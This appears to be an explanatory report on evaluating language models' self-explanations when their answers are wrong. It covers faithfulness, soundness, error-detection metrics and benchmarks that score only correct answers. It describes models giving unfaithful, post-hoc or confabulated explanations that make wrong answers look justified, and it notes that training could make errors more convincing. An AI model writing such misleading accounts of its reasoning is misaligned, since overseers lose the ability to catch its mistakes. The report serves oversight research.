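# Evaluating AI self-explanations on the cases where the model is wrong

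## What is a self-explanation, and what can be measured about it?

A self-explanation is an AI model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce these accounts on request, usually fluently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) counts both free-text justifications and step-by-step reasoning as self-explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) also includes lists of the input words that mattered most and statements of how a different input would have changed the answer.

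People who oversee AI systems hope that an explanation will show when the answer is wrong. Testing this requires failure cases, which are items where the model answers incorrectly or breaks its instructions. Several established benchmarks can't be used for this because they use correct-only scoring, meaning they rate explanations only on items the model answered correctly. Testing explanations on failure cases also requires deciding what to measure. An explanation can be convincing, accurate about the model, correct about the world, or useful for catching mistakes, and these properties differ most clearly when the answer is wrong.

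### Before the answer or after it

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes explanations written before the answer from those written after it. A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes first and then has in its context when it generates the answer, so the text can influence the answer. A post-hoc explanation is written with the answer already in context, so it cannot have influenced the answer. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls these two orders "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain".

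A model may fix its answer before it writes the first step of its chain of thought. The chain of thought then defends a decision already made, as a post-hoc explanation does, instead of revealing how the model decided. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studies such cases. Users of commercial products may also see neither kind of explanation in its original form. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary of the model's reasoning and withhold the raw text.

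### Why overseers lean on explanations

Readers need explanations mainly for answers they cannot check directly, and there may be more of these as models take on harder work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes the concern that people may no longer be able to verify outputs efficiently, and so may not know whether a model is behaving as they intend. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In everyday use, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

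A person checking a model's answer has the question, the answer and whatever the model writes in support. One safety strategy, "externalized reasoning oversight", has the model think out loud and uses that reasoning to supervise it. Siegel and colleagues note that this works only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision.

### One wrong diagnosis, four explanations

An invented case helps distinguish the properties. A 58-year-old man, a smoker with high blood pressure, arrives at a hospital with a sudden tearing pain that runs from his chest to his back. His blood pressure is 170 in the right arm and 130 in the left. His family doctor's referral note ends with "probably a heart attack". He actually has a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, and both the back pain and the difference in blood pressure between his arms point to it. A model reads the notes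 and answers "heart attack". The error is dangerous because some heart attack drugs can kill a patient with a torn aorta.

Four versions of the case have the same wrong answer, but each has a different explanation. Because the case is invented, we can stipulate what led the model to its answer.

| Explanation | What the model writes | What led it to the answer | Faithful? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
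| Misjudged reading | A gap of 40 between the arms is normal, which rules out a torn aorta. A heart attack is the likeliest cause left. | Its mistaken belief about the gap | Yes | No: a gap that large is a warning sign |
| Invented scan | The heart scan shows a blocked artery, so this is a heart attack. | The referral note | No | No: the patient has had no scan |
| Mismatched reasons | The pain runs to the back and the arm pressures differ, as they do with a torn aorta. The diagnosis is a heart attack. | The referral note | No | No: the reasons support another diagnosis |
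| Omitted note | The patient is an older smoker with high blood pressure and sudden chest pain. The commonest serious cause is a heart attack. | The referral note | No | It looks sound: the facts are true and the inference is reasonable |

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents what led the model to its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to keep the two apart. They warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it, such as a judge reading a prediction of reoffending. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader where a doctor would spot flawed reasoning. In the example of the misjudged reading, a patient might well accept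 the explanation, while an emergency physician would stop at the claim that a gap of 40 is normal.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can watch the model make its decision. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. For chains of thought, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the written steps are weak evidence about the model's computation.

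Another approach is to change the question and see whether the answer changes. If the model answers "torn aorta" once the referral note is deleted, the note mattered, and an explanation that never mentions it is unfaithful. An early test of this type inserted a random word into a question and, whenever the word changed the answer, checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could pass this test by copying the entire question into every explanation, since the copy would include any influential word. Their own version measures the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Copying the question earns no credit, because the explanation then mentions every inserted word, including those that didn't change the answer.

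Soundness is whether the facts and logical steps in an explanation are correct, regardless of what led the model to its answer. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) divide it into two criteria: a step should agree with the information in the question, and it should follow from the steps before it. Cox and colleagues classify explanations of wrong answers similarly. They use "confabulation" for cases where the conclusion follows but a premise is false, as with the invented scan, and "non-entailment" for cases where the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow, which fits the mismatched reasons.

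Soundness and faithfulness vary independently. The misjudged reading is an example of a faithful but unsound explanation, because it reports how the model actually reached its answer, and that reasoning contains a mistake. The omitted note is an example of an explanation that looks sound but is unfaithful. In strict logic, no explanation of a wrong answer can be sound, because a sound argument has true premises that guarantee its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* notes that sound arguments therefore always end with true conclusions. But diagnosis relies mostly on what is likely, and a reasonable inference from true facts can still lead to the wrong disease.

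Papers in this literature don't use terms consistently. Nwadike and colleagues use "validity" for roughly what this report calls soundness. Lee and Hockenmaier report that "faithfulness" in work on reasoning traces most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to soundness than to an accurate account of the model.

### Predicting the model

A further property, counterfactual simulatability, is how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model says that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should then expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and if it does not, the explanation has given the reader a false picture of the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the idea into a comparison. A predictor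 sees a model's verdict on one heart patient and guesses its verdict on a similar patient, perhaps one who differs only in age, first without the explanation and then with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. A negative score means the explanation misled the predictor. Someone who had read the omitted-note explanation would wrongly expect the model to answer "heart attack" with or without the referral note. Someone who had read the misjudged reading could correctly predict that the model will also miss the next torn aorta. Because the score measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour, an explanation can score well even when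 every answer involved is false.

### Catching the error

Error-detection value is the property that matters most to an overseer. It measures how much an explanation improves a reader's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, compared with seeing the answer alone. It is distinct from the other properties. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its output by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works.

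*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In the paper's main example, a person who is told only that a maze has a path to the exit must solve the maze to check, but if the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. On this view, faithfulness is largely irrelevant when someone has a single decision to make, though Fok and Weld allow that faithful explanations may help with debugging a system.

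The diagnosis example mostly supports them. The mismatched reasons reveal the error to any attentive reader, even one without medical training, because the text names a different disease. The invented scan reveals it to anyone who looks for the scan in the patient's file. The misjudged reading helps a physician, who knows what a gap of 40 means, but probably does little for the patient. Faithfulness helps somewhat in that case because the explanation shows the faulty step, but the reader needs expert knowledge to recognize the fault. The explanation that omits the note gives readers no sign of the error, and it may be worse than no explanation if it persuades someone who would have doubted the answer alone.

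A flawed explanation does not prove the answer wrong. If a model says a maze can be solved and draws a path that crosses a wall, that path is invalid, but a valid one may still exist. The answer can be right or wrong and the explanation good or bad, which gives four combinations. Here, a "good" explanation is one that passes whatever check the reader applies.

| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
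|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The reader accepts it, correctly | The reader may reject a right answer |
| Wrong answer | The reader may accept an error | The explanation exposes the error |

An overseer most needs to see the bottom row, the wrong answers. Those with good explanations are the harmful ones, and those with bad explanations are where reading the explanation helps. Scoring explanations only on correct answers leaves out both. The top right cell, right answers with bad explanations, also matters because if bad explanations are nearly as common beside right answers as beside wrong ones, spotting one tells the reader very little. Such cases can be common. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a test of step-by-step mathematics solutions, in which the rate of invalid reasoning behind correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

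### Counting acceptances and rejections

Measuring error-detection value requires counting what readers do. As an invented example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of readers sees only the answers, and a comparable group also sees the explanations.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
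| Answer with explanation | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that a reader or detector accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that a reader or detector rejects. When readers see the explanations, the miss rate rises from 9 in 20 (45%) to 12 in 20 (60%), and the false-alarm rate falls from 20 in 80 (25%) to 8 in 80 (10%). Acceptance therefore rises by 15 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, so readers become more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. Readers with explanations judge 80 of the 100 answers correctly, against 71 for readers without them, only because most of the answers are right.

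False trust looks at the same counts from the side of the person who has just accepted an answer. Palod and colleagues define it as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

Here false trust rises from 9 in 69 (13%) to 12 in 84 (14%), a much smaller increase than in the miss rate. It also depends heavily on how often the model errs. If 50 of the 100 answers were wrong and the second group's miss rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, false trust would rise to 30 in 75 (40%). A low figure is not always good, either. Palod and colleagues point out that a reader who rejects every answer would have the lowest false trust, but would also reject every right answer.

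## Why do benchmarks score explanations only where the answer is right?

The practice of scoring explanations only where the answer is right grew out of research on models that learn to imitate human explanations. Researchers usually considered an explanation good if it argued well for the right answer. An explanation of a wrong answer could not meet this standard, so there seemed little point in grading it.

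### e-SNLI

In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a set of human-written explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the annotator explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. The annotators knew the right label when they wrote, so every explanation is meant to argue for it.

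Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, trained a model to choose a label and then explain it. The usual automatic measure, BLEU, counts the word sequences that two texts share. The model's explanations scored 22.40 when compared with the human ones, about the same as one annotator's compared with another's (22.51). Camburu concluded that BLEU was unreliable here and graded the explanations for the first 100 test items by hand, with partial credit for incomplete arguments. The model labeled 80 of the 100 items correctly, and its explanations for those 80 scored only 34.68%.

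The 20 explanations of wrong labels did not count. The part of the model that wrote explanations received the predicted label as its first input, and Camburu reasoned that nobody should expect a correct explanation from a model that starts from a wrong label. In the thesis, a "correct" explanation is a valid argument for the true label, and Camburu warns readers not to confuse correctness with faithfulness. An explanation of a wrong label therefore fails by definition, and grading it shows only that the label was wrong.

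This reasoning fits a model that answers first. But Camburu used the same measure for two models that explain first. In these models, a separate component picks the label from the explanation alone, so no wrong label comes before the explanation. The two models scored 49.80% and 64.27% on it, and they labeled about 82% of the whole test set correctly, against 84% for the answer-first model. When Camburu tested the label-picking component separately, it chose the right label 96.83% of the time. This suggests that most of the wrong labels began with faulty explanations, which the measure leaves out.

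The thesis also contains a good reason to read explanations of wrong answers. In one test item, the first sentence describes people facing the camera, and the annotators had decided that this implies they are posing for a picture. The answer-first model chose "neutral". Camburu inferred from its explanation that the model had missed the words "facing the camera", and judged the explanation otherwise correct. The explanation added nothing to the model's score, but it is useful to someone trying to understand the error, provided it is faithful, which the thesis leaves open.

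Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, used the same measure for a new system and also reported the plain number of correct explanations. The two figures rank the systems differently:

| System | Right labels, out of 100 | Correct explanations | Share of right labels with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu's best explain-first model, rebuilt | 77 | 71.2 | 92.47% |
| NILE, one version | 91 | 82.4 | 90.55% |

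The explanation counts are averages over five annotators. The older system does slightly better if only explanations for correct labels count, but NILE gives a user about 11 more correct explanations per 100 questions.

### e-ViL and its formula

A benchmark can avoid this ambiguity by combining the task score with the explanation score. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) did this for models that answer questions about images, comparing four models on three datasets. Its task score, S_T, is usually the share of right answers, and its explanation score, S_E, comes from human ratings.

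For each model and dataset, the researchers took 300 items the model had answered correctly. Annotators first answered the question themselves, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. The annotators then saw two explanations, one from the model and one from a human, without knowing which was which. They judged whether each explanation justified the answer, with the image and question in view. A "yes" counted as 1, a "weak yes" as 2/3, a "weak no" as 1/3 and a "no" as 0. Three annotators rated each item, and S_E is the average score.

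This procedure works only if the model and the annotator give the same answer and the human explanation supports it. To rate explanations of wrong answers, the researchers would have had to show annotators the model's answer and ask whether the explanation supported it.

The overall score is the product of the two:

S_O = S_T × S_E

Kayser and colleagues did not want to favor models that produce a few good explanations but do poorly on the task. On VQA-X, a dataset of questions about photographs, the model RVT scored higher than FME on explanations (67.1 against 63.2) but lower on the task (68.6 against 75.5). FME therefore had the higher overall score, 47.7 to 46.0.

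Multiplying accuracy by the average explanation score gives the same result as averaging over all items and giving every explanation of a wrong answer a zero. For example, the model PJ-X answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on VCR, a dataset of film scenes, and its explanations of right answers averaged 0.527. For every 100 questions, the 39 explanations of right answers total about 20.6 points and the other 61 get zero without anyone reading them, so the overall score is 20.6 out of 100.

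Kayser and colleagues score explanations of wrong answers as zero because they adopt, "for now", a "simplified scenario" in which an explanation is always false if it justifies an incorrect answer. They cite three earlier papers that did the same. They also applied the rule to human explanations when they checked the quality of e-SNLI-VE, the image version of e-SNLI that they built for the benchmark. If an item's label was wrong, they counted its explanation as bad.

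The assumption is weakest where people disagree about the right answer. Three of the researchers independently labelled 100 examples from e-SNLI-VE, and all three agreed on only 54. They disagreed, for example, about whether a face looked sad and how many people make a crowd. In such cases, an answer that differs from the official one may be reasonable and well explained, but the formula still gives it a zero.

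Each model was rated on questions it had answered correctly, so the four models faced partly different questions. Kayser and colleagues considered using only items that every model had answered correctly, but decided against it because a future model might get some of them wrong, which would make the benchmark harder to reuse. The selection would also favour questions that the weakest model could answer. Instead, they shuffled the test items once and, for each model, took the first 300 it had answered correctly, so that the samples overlapped as much as possible. This reduces the bias towards easy questions but probably does not remove it, since a weak model's right answers are still likely to be on the easier items.

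The filter also limited a side study of whether automatic measures could replace human raters. Across 3,566 model explanations, the best measure correlated at only 0.293 with the human ratings. All of those explanations accompanied right answers, so the study could not show whether the measures agree with human raters more or less closely when the answer is wrong.

### The case for leaving errors out

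One good reason, and the most practical, is that human reference explanations exist only for the right label. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers typically evaluate e-SNLI-type systems by their label accuracy and by the BLEU overlap between their explanations and the human ones. If the model predicts "neutral" and the reference supports "contradiction", the overlap compares arguments for different conclusions. New references would not help much, because nobody can write a correct argument for a false label.

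Wrong answers already lower a separate accuracy score. If they also lowered the explanation score, a developer could not tell whether a model with a low explanation score was bad at answering or bad at explaining. e-ViL reports S_T for answers and S_E for explanations, and combines them in S_O for anyone who wants a single number.

There is also a safety argument that rewarding well-made explanations of wrong answers would encourage models to defend errors. In the torn-aorta example from the previous section, the explanation that omitted the referral note would score very well because it looks sound. Training a model to raise such a score might make its mistakes more convincing.

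Finally, scoring explanations for right answers can reveal when a model is right for bad reasons. Camburu trained a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It got 66 of 100 labels right by relying on word associations, but a matching model that wrote explanations from the same sentence scored only 6.83 out of 100. Camburu also tested the answer-first model on MultiNLI, which draws its sentences from other kinds of text. The model chose the right label about 57% of the time, but in a hand-graded sample, only 1.92% of its explanations for right labels were correct.

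These arguments support giving no credit when an explanation justifies a wrong answer. They are much weaker reasons for not examining the explanation at all, because an automatic zero for a wrong answer adds no information beyond the accuracy score.

Benchmarks can also work around the lack of reference explanations for wrong answers. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) showed raters the input, the model's predicted label and its explanation, and asked whether the explanation supported that label. This method needs no reference explanation, and the researchers describe no step that removes wrong answers. On 100 e-SNLI items, the raters accepted 90% of the largest model's explanations and 78% of the dataset's own human-written ones. The drawback, as expected from the safety argument, is that a skilful defence of a wrong label can earn full credit.

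### Faithfulness tests need no answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg give the clearest argument against using right answers as the standard. Their guidelines for testing faithfulness include a rule against using gold labels, the answers that human annotators have marked as correct. They argue that we should be able to interpret a model's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones. They add that gold labels bring in human expectations of what the model should do, which pushes the test towards plausibility.

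In a related guideline, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings of explanation quality. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. By this standard, the hand grading in e-SNLI and the ratings in e-ViL cannot test faithfulness, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Neither project claims to measure faithfulness. Camburu separates it from correctness, and Kayser and colleagues leave it to future work. They ask whether a model can give a good argument for the right answer, while Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether an explanation reports how the model reached its answer. In the version of the aorta example where the model took a pressure gap of 40 between the arms for normal, its explanation would pass an ideal faithfulness test but score zero under e-ViL's formula. If the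 referral note had said "probably a torn aorta", and the model had copied that diagnosis but cited the back pain and the arm pressures as its reasons, the explanation would be unfaithful, but raters would probably give it full marks.

Experiments with two versions of NILE show a similar gap. NILE writes one explanation for each possible label, and a second component chooses a label using the explanations and the sentence pair. Kumar and Talukdar replaced the explanations with random ones that supported the same labels but came from other sentence pairs. If the content of the explanations matters, accuracy should drop sharply.

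| Version | Right labels with a correct explanation | Accuracy with its own explanations | Accuracy with swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reject mismatched explanations | 90.55% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| Without that training | 91.82% | 91.6% | 88.1% |

Human annotators rated the explanations of both versions about equally good. But swapping the explanations cut the first version's accuracy almost to the one-in-three level of guessing, which shows that it depended heavily on their content, while the second version hardly needed them. Scoring explanation quality on right answers could not have revealed this difference. Strictly, the swap test also breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, because it measures accuracy against gold labels. Counting how many answers changed after the swap would have avoided this.

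Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a master's thesis, proposed a faithfulness score for e-ViL that needs no answer key. It estimates how much each part of the input mattered to the answer, and how much each part mattered to the explanation. If the two patterns match, the explanation probably drew on the same information as the answer. The formula compares the patterns separately for text and image, using the cosine, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and −1 when they are opposite:

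S_F = ½ × [(1 + cos_text) ÷ 2 + (1 + cos_image) ÷ 2]

Ambsdorf tested the faithfulness score on altered versions of e-UG, the best of the e-ViL models. In one version, the part that writes explanations could use only the internal features of the part that answers. In another, it received only the text of the question and the answer, so it had no information about how the model reached that answer. On e-SNLI-VE, the two versions were nearly equal on METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations (19.39 and 19.15), but the text half of the faithfulness score was 0.65 for the first and 0.45 for the second.

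The score is not yet reliable, however. On VQA-X the order reversed, with scores of 0.49 and 0.60, and Ambsdorf suggests that this dataset may be too small for its 3,129 possible answers. Ambsdorf also acknowledges that a match between the patterns is only indirect evidence, because two processes can rely on the same inputs and use them differently.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, and suggest measuring how faithful explanations are for particular groups of inputs. The inputs a model answers wrongly could be one such group. Researchers would score every explanation without the answer key, then use the key to compare explanations of right answers with explanations of wrong ones. Measuring error-detection value requires the key, because researchers can't count the errors a reader caught without knowing which answers were wrong.

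### How common is the practice?

The evaluations described so far treat wrong answers in several ways:

| Evaluation | What a high score means | Treatment of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Camburu, hand grading | The explanation argues correctly for the true label | Left out |
| Kumar and Talukdar, human ratings | Annotators judge the explanation correct | Left out of the percentage |
| Narang and colleagues, human ratings | The explanation supports the predicted label | No filter described |
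| Kayser and colleagues, S_E | The explanation justifies the right answer | Left out |
| Kayser and colleagues, S_O | The answer is right and the explanation justifies it | Zero for every explanation |
| Ambsdorf, S_F | The same inputs mattered to the answer and the explanation | Not excluded by the formula |

None of these human ratings is reported separately for right and wrong answers. S_F, in the last row, does not depend on the answer key, but it can still end up covering only right answers because it needs an explanation to compare with the answer. According to a caption in Ambsdorf's thesis, the models generate explanations only if the answer matches the official one, and one sample has a dash in place of the explanation for a wrong answer. Wherever that rule applies, S_F cannot score wrong answers.

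These evaluations first appeared between 2018 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of how common correct-only scoring is now. Three measures from the more recent work introduced in the previous section do not require the filter. The inserted-word test of Siegel and colleagues (2025) and the prediction score of Mayne and colleagues (2026) work the same way whether or not the model was right. False trust, the measure used by Palod and colleagues (2026), is informative only if some answers are wrong.

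All three measure something other than the quality of the argument, so they are not direct replacements for the e-SNLI and e-ViL scores. They show that researchers can now evaluate explanations of wrong answers, but benchmarks that rate the quality of explanations may still leave those answers out.

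## What can a score on right answers hide?

If a benchmark scored every explanation a model wrote, including those for wrong answers, the average would have two parts:

average score = a × s_R + (1 − a) × s_W

Here a is the model's accuracy, s_R is the average score of its explanations for right answers, and s_W is the average for wrong answers. Correct-only scoring measures s_R, and the benchmark usually reports a as well. Neither number gives any information about s_W, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The *e-ViL* formula multiplies accuracy by s_R, which is equivalent to setting s_W to zero for every model.

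### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their explanations of those answers score 0.8 on average. Both get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on the formula. People who read the explanations notice 70 of model A's 100 errors but only 10 of model B's 100, so they miss 30 and 90 respectively. If they accept every right answer, false trust is 30 in 930 (3%) for model A and 90 in 990 (9%) for model B.

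Including the scores for explanations of errors in the average helps very little, because errors are only a tenth of the items. Even if s_W rose from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.1, from 0.72 to 0.82. If each exposed error scores one point, model A gets 0.79 and model B gets 0.73, a small difference even though readers miss three times as many of model B's errors. The problem gets worse as models improve. At 99% accuracy, s_W can change the average by only 0.01.

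A pooled average can also rank the models wrongly. Suppose raters ask whether each explanation justifies the answer, as in *e-ViL*, and give a point to each one that makes a wrong answer look justified. Model B now earns 90 points for its errors and model A earns 30.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on right answers (s_R) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy × s_R | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Errors that readers miss | 30 | 90 |
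| Average over all items, with credit for exposing an error | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Average over all items, with credit for justifying an error | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Published results occasionally make it possible to work out s_W. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, built a model that answers questions about images and explains its answers. They reported "filtered" scores, which cover only right answers, and "unfiltered" scores, which cover all of them. On VQA-X, the model was right 83.07% of the time. Its explanations averaged 51.5 filtered and 48.7 unfiltered on ROUGE-L, which measures how far a text shares its words and word order with a human explanation. If accuracy and the filter used the same definition of a right answer, the formula gives:

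s_W = (48.7 − 0.8307 × 51.5) ÷ 0.1693 ≈ 35

Explanations of wrong answers scored about 16 points lower than explanations of right ones, but the two published averages differ by less than 3. Even the score of 35 doesn't show whether a reader could have caught the errors, because an explanation could differ from a human argument for the right answer whether it revealed the error or disguised it.

### Why right answers are a poor guide to wrong ones

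Leaving out s_W matters more because s_R does not reliably predict it. A model's errors tend to occur on harder and less familiar items, where the model is also more likely to misread the evidence or lack the facts that a good explanation needs.

A shortcut can also produce right answers on some items and wrong answers on others, with much the same explanation each time. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked models whether an image would persuade people to follow a message such as "Make coffee at home". The models often treated any object related to the message as enough evidence. One judged a picture of a kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although human ratings put the picture in the unpersuasive group. When four small models explained before answering, they recognized 77% to 94% of the persuasive images, but only 51%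 to 58% of the images they called persuasive were. If an image with a coffee machine did persuade people, a rater would probably accept the machine as a relevant and true reason, so scoring explanations only on right answers would reward the same shortcut that causes the errors.

*Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how far the two scores can diverge. Its test has 720 radiology cases, with about eight images per case and five possible diagnoses. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right diagnosis in 57.2% of cases, so scoring only the explanations for correct answers would skip about 43% of its explanations.

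For four other models, the researchers split each explanation into steps. GPT-5 then judged whether each step was factually correct and whether it was critical to the diagnosis. On a smaller set of steps, its verdicts on correctness agreed well with those of two medical experts. The table shows the share of steps that GPT-5 judged correct:

| Model | All steps, right answers | All steps, wrong answers | Critical steps, right answers | Critical steps, wrong answers |
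|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.8% | 63.6% | 95.9% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 76.5% | 54.2% | 96.7% | 85.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 75.8% | 54.9% | 95.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81.3% | 53.2% | 97.1% | 52.2% |

The four models score within 2 percentage points of one another on the critical steps behind right answers, but their scores are spread over 33 points on the critical steps behind wrong answers. Qwen has the highest score when it is right and the lowest when it is wrong.

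The exact figures are uncertain. Yao and colleagues used all 720 cases for GPT-5 but a random 100 for each of the other models, so each of those models' scores on wrong answers rests on only 61 to 114 critical steps. Part of the drop from right to wrong answers also comes from how the steps were judged. The judge saw the published discussion of each case, so it would normally mark a step that concludes in favor of the wrong disease as incorrect. But this applies to every model, so it does not explain why the models differ so much.

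It is also unclear which of these models an overseer should prefer. When Qwen is wrong, nearly half of its critical steps contain a mistake that a reader might catch, compared with about one in seven for InternVL. InternVL's explanations for wrong answers are sounder, but they may give a reader less to notice. A convincing explanation helps the reader when the answer is right but hurts them when it is wrong. Training a model to write more convincing explanations should raise s_R, but it may also lower the share of errors that readers notice.

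Two of GPT-5's errors show how much one model's explanations of wrong answers can differ. In one case, a young woman's scans showed blood vessels compressing her bowel and, in two other places, her veins. GPT-5 diagnosed only the bowel compression. Its explanation was coherent and cited measurements that do indicate that condition, so a reader who had not studied the other images would have had little reason to object. In the other, a man had parasitic cysts in his brain, lungs and liver. GPT-5 answered "brain abscess" and wrote that the imaging findings, "although not described, would likely show" a local infection. Anyone who knew that the question included scans would see that the model had guessed what they showed.

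### Different models are scored on different questions

Scoring explanations only when the answer is right also makes it hard to compare how well models explain their right answers, because a weaker model's right answers tend to be on easier questions. This can reverse the models' ranking.

Suppose a test has 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. A newer model explains its right answers better than an older model on both kinds:

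| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered correctly | 600 | 600 |
| Average explanation score on those | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Hard questions answered correctly | 100 | 300 |
| Average explanation score on those | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Score on all right answers (s_R) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy × s_R | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The newer model has the lower s_R because a third of its right answers are on hard questions, compared with a seventh of the older model's. Multiplying s_R by accuracy puts the newer model back ahead, but the product no longer measures explanation quality alone.

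This may have happened in Kumar and Talukdar's comparison on e-SNLI. NILE had 14 more right labels and 11.2 more correct explanations than the older system, but a slightly lower percentage of its right labels had correct explanations. Suppose NILE got every item right that the older system did, and explained those items equally well. Then 11.2 of its 14 extra right answers, or 80%, would have had correct explanations. That alone would account for NILE's lower percentage, even though it did no worse on the items both systems got right.

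Scoring explanations only on wrong answers does not remove this problem, because the models get different questions wrong. A very accurate model's errors are mostly on questions that other models get wrong too, while a weaker model also fails on easy ones. Some of the spread in scores among the four radiology models may therefore come from which cases they got wrong rather than how they explain errors.

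### Right answers with flawed reasons

A test that checks only answers gives full credit to a right answer with bad reasons. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, studied this in GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. They gave it 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Physicians checked each part against the official explanation.

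GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the physicians did without looking anything up (77.8%). But for 35.5% of its right answers, at least one part of the explanation was flawed. The image description was flawed for 27.2%, the reasoning for 12.4% and the medical knowledge for 8.9%. In one case, the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. GPT-4V gave both a right answer and an explanation with no recorded flaw on about 53% of the questions.

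The true rate of flaws could be higher or lower. Only one physician rated each explanation in the main analysis, and when additional physicians rated 34 of the cases, they agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. Jin and colleagues also found that in specialties where the physician had answered more questions correctly, the physician tended to report more flaws. Some raters may therefore have missed flaws because they did not know enough to see them.

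More recent work has found the same problem in other models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning texts from three small models and classified the reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their right answers as flawed. Any text that scored below 0.8 for reasoning counted as flawed, so the figure depends on that cut-off. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test built from real patient cases that leading models get wrong, expert graders noted that the reasoning varied widely even among answers they had marked correct.

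Scoring explanations only on right answers can detect these flaws, but an average can still hide how they are distributed. An average of 0.8 could mean that every explanation has a small flaw, or that four in five are perfect and the rest are worthless.

A score on right answers also can't tell an overseer how seriously to take a flaw, since that depends on how often the same kind of flaw accompanies wrong answers. The step counts that Yao and colleagues report for GPT-5 fill in all four combinations:

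| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps | Share incorrect | Share incorrect, critical steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,311 | 592 | 15% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 1,605 | 917 | 36% | 25% |

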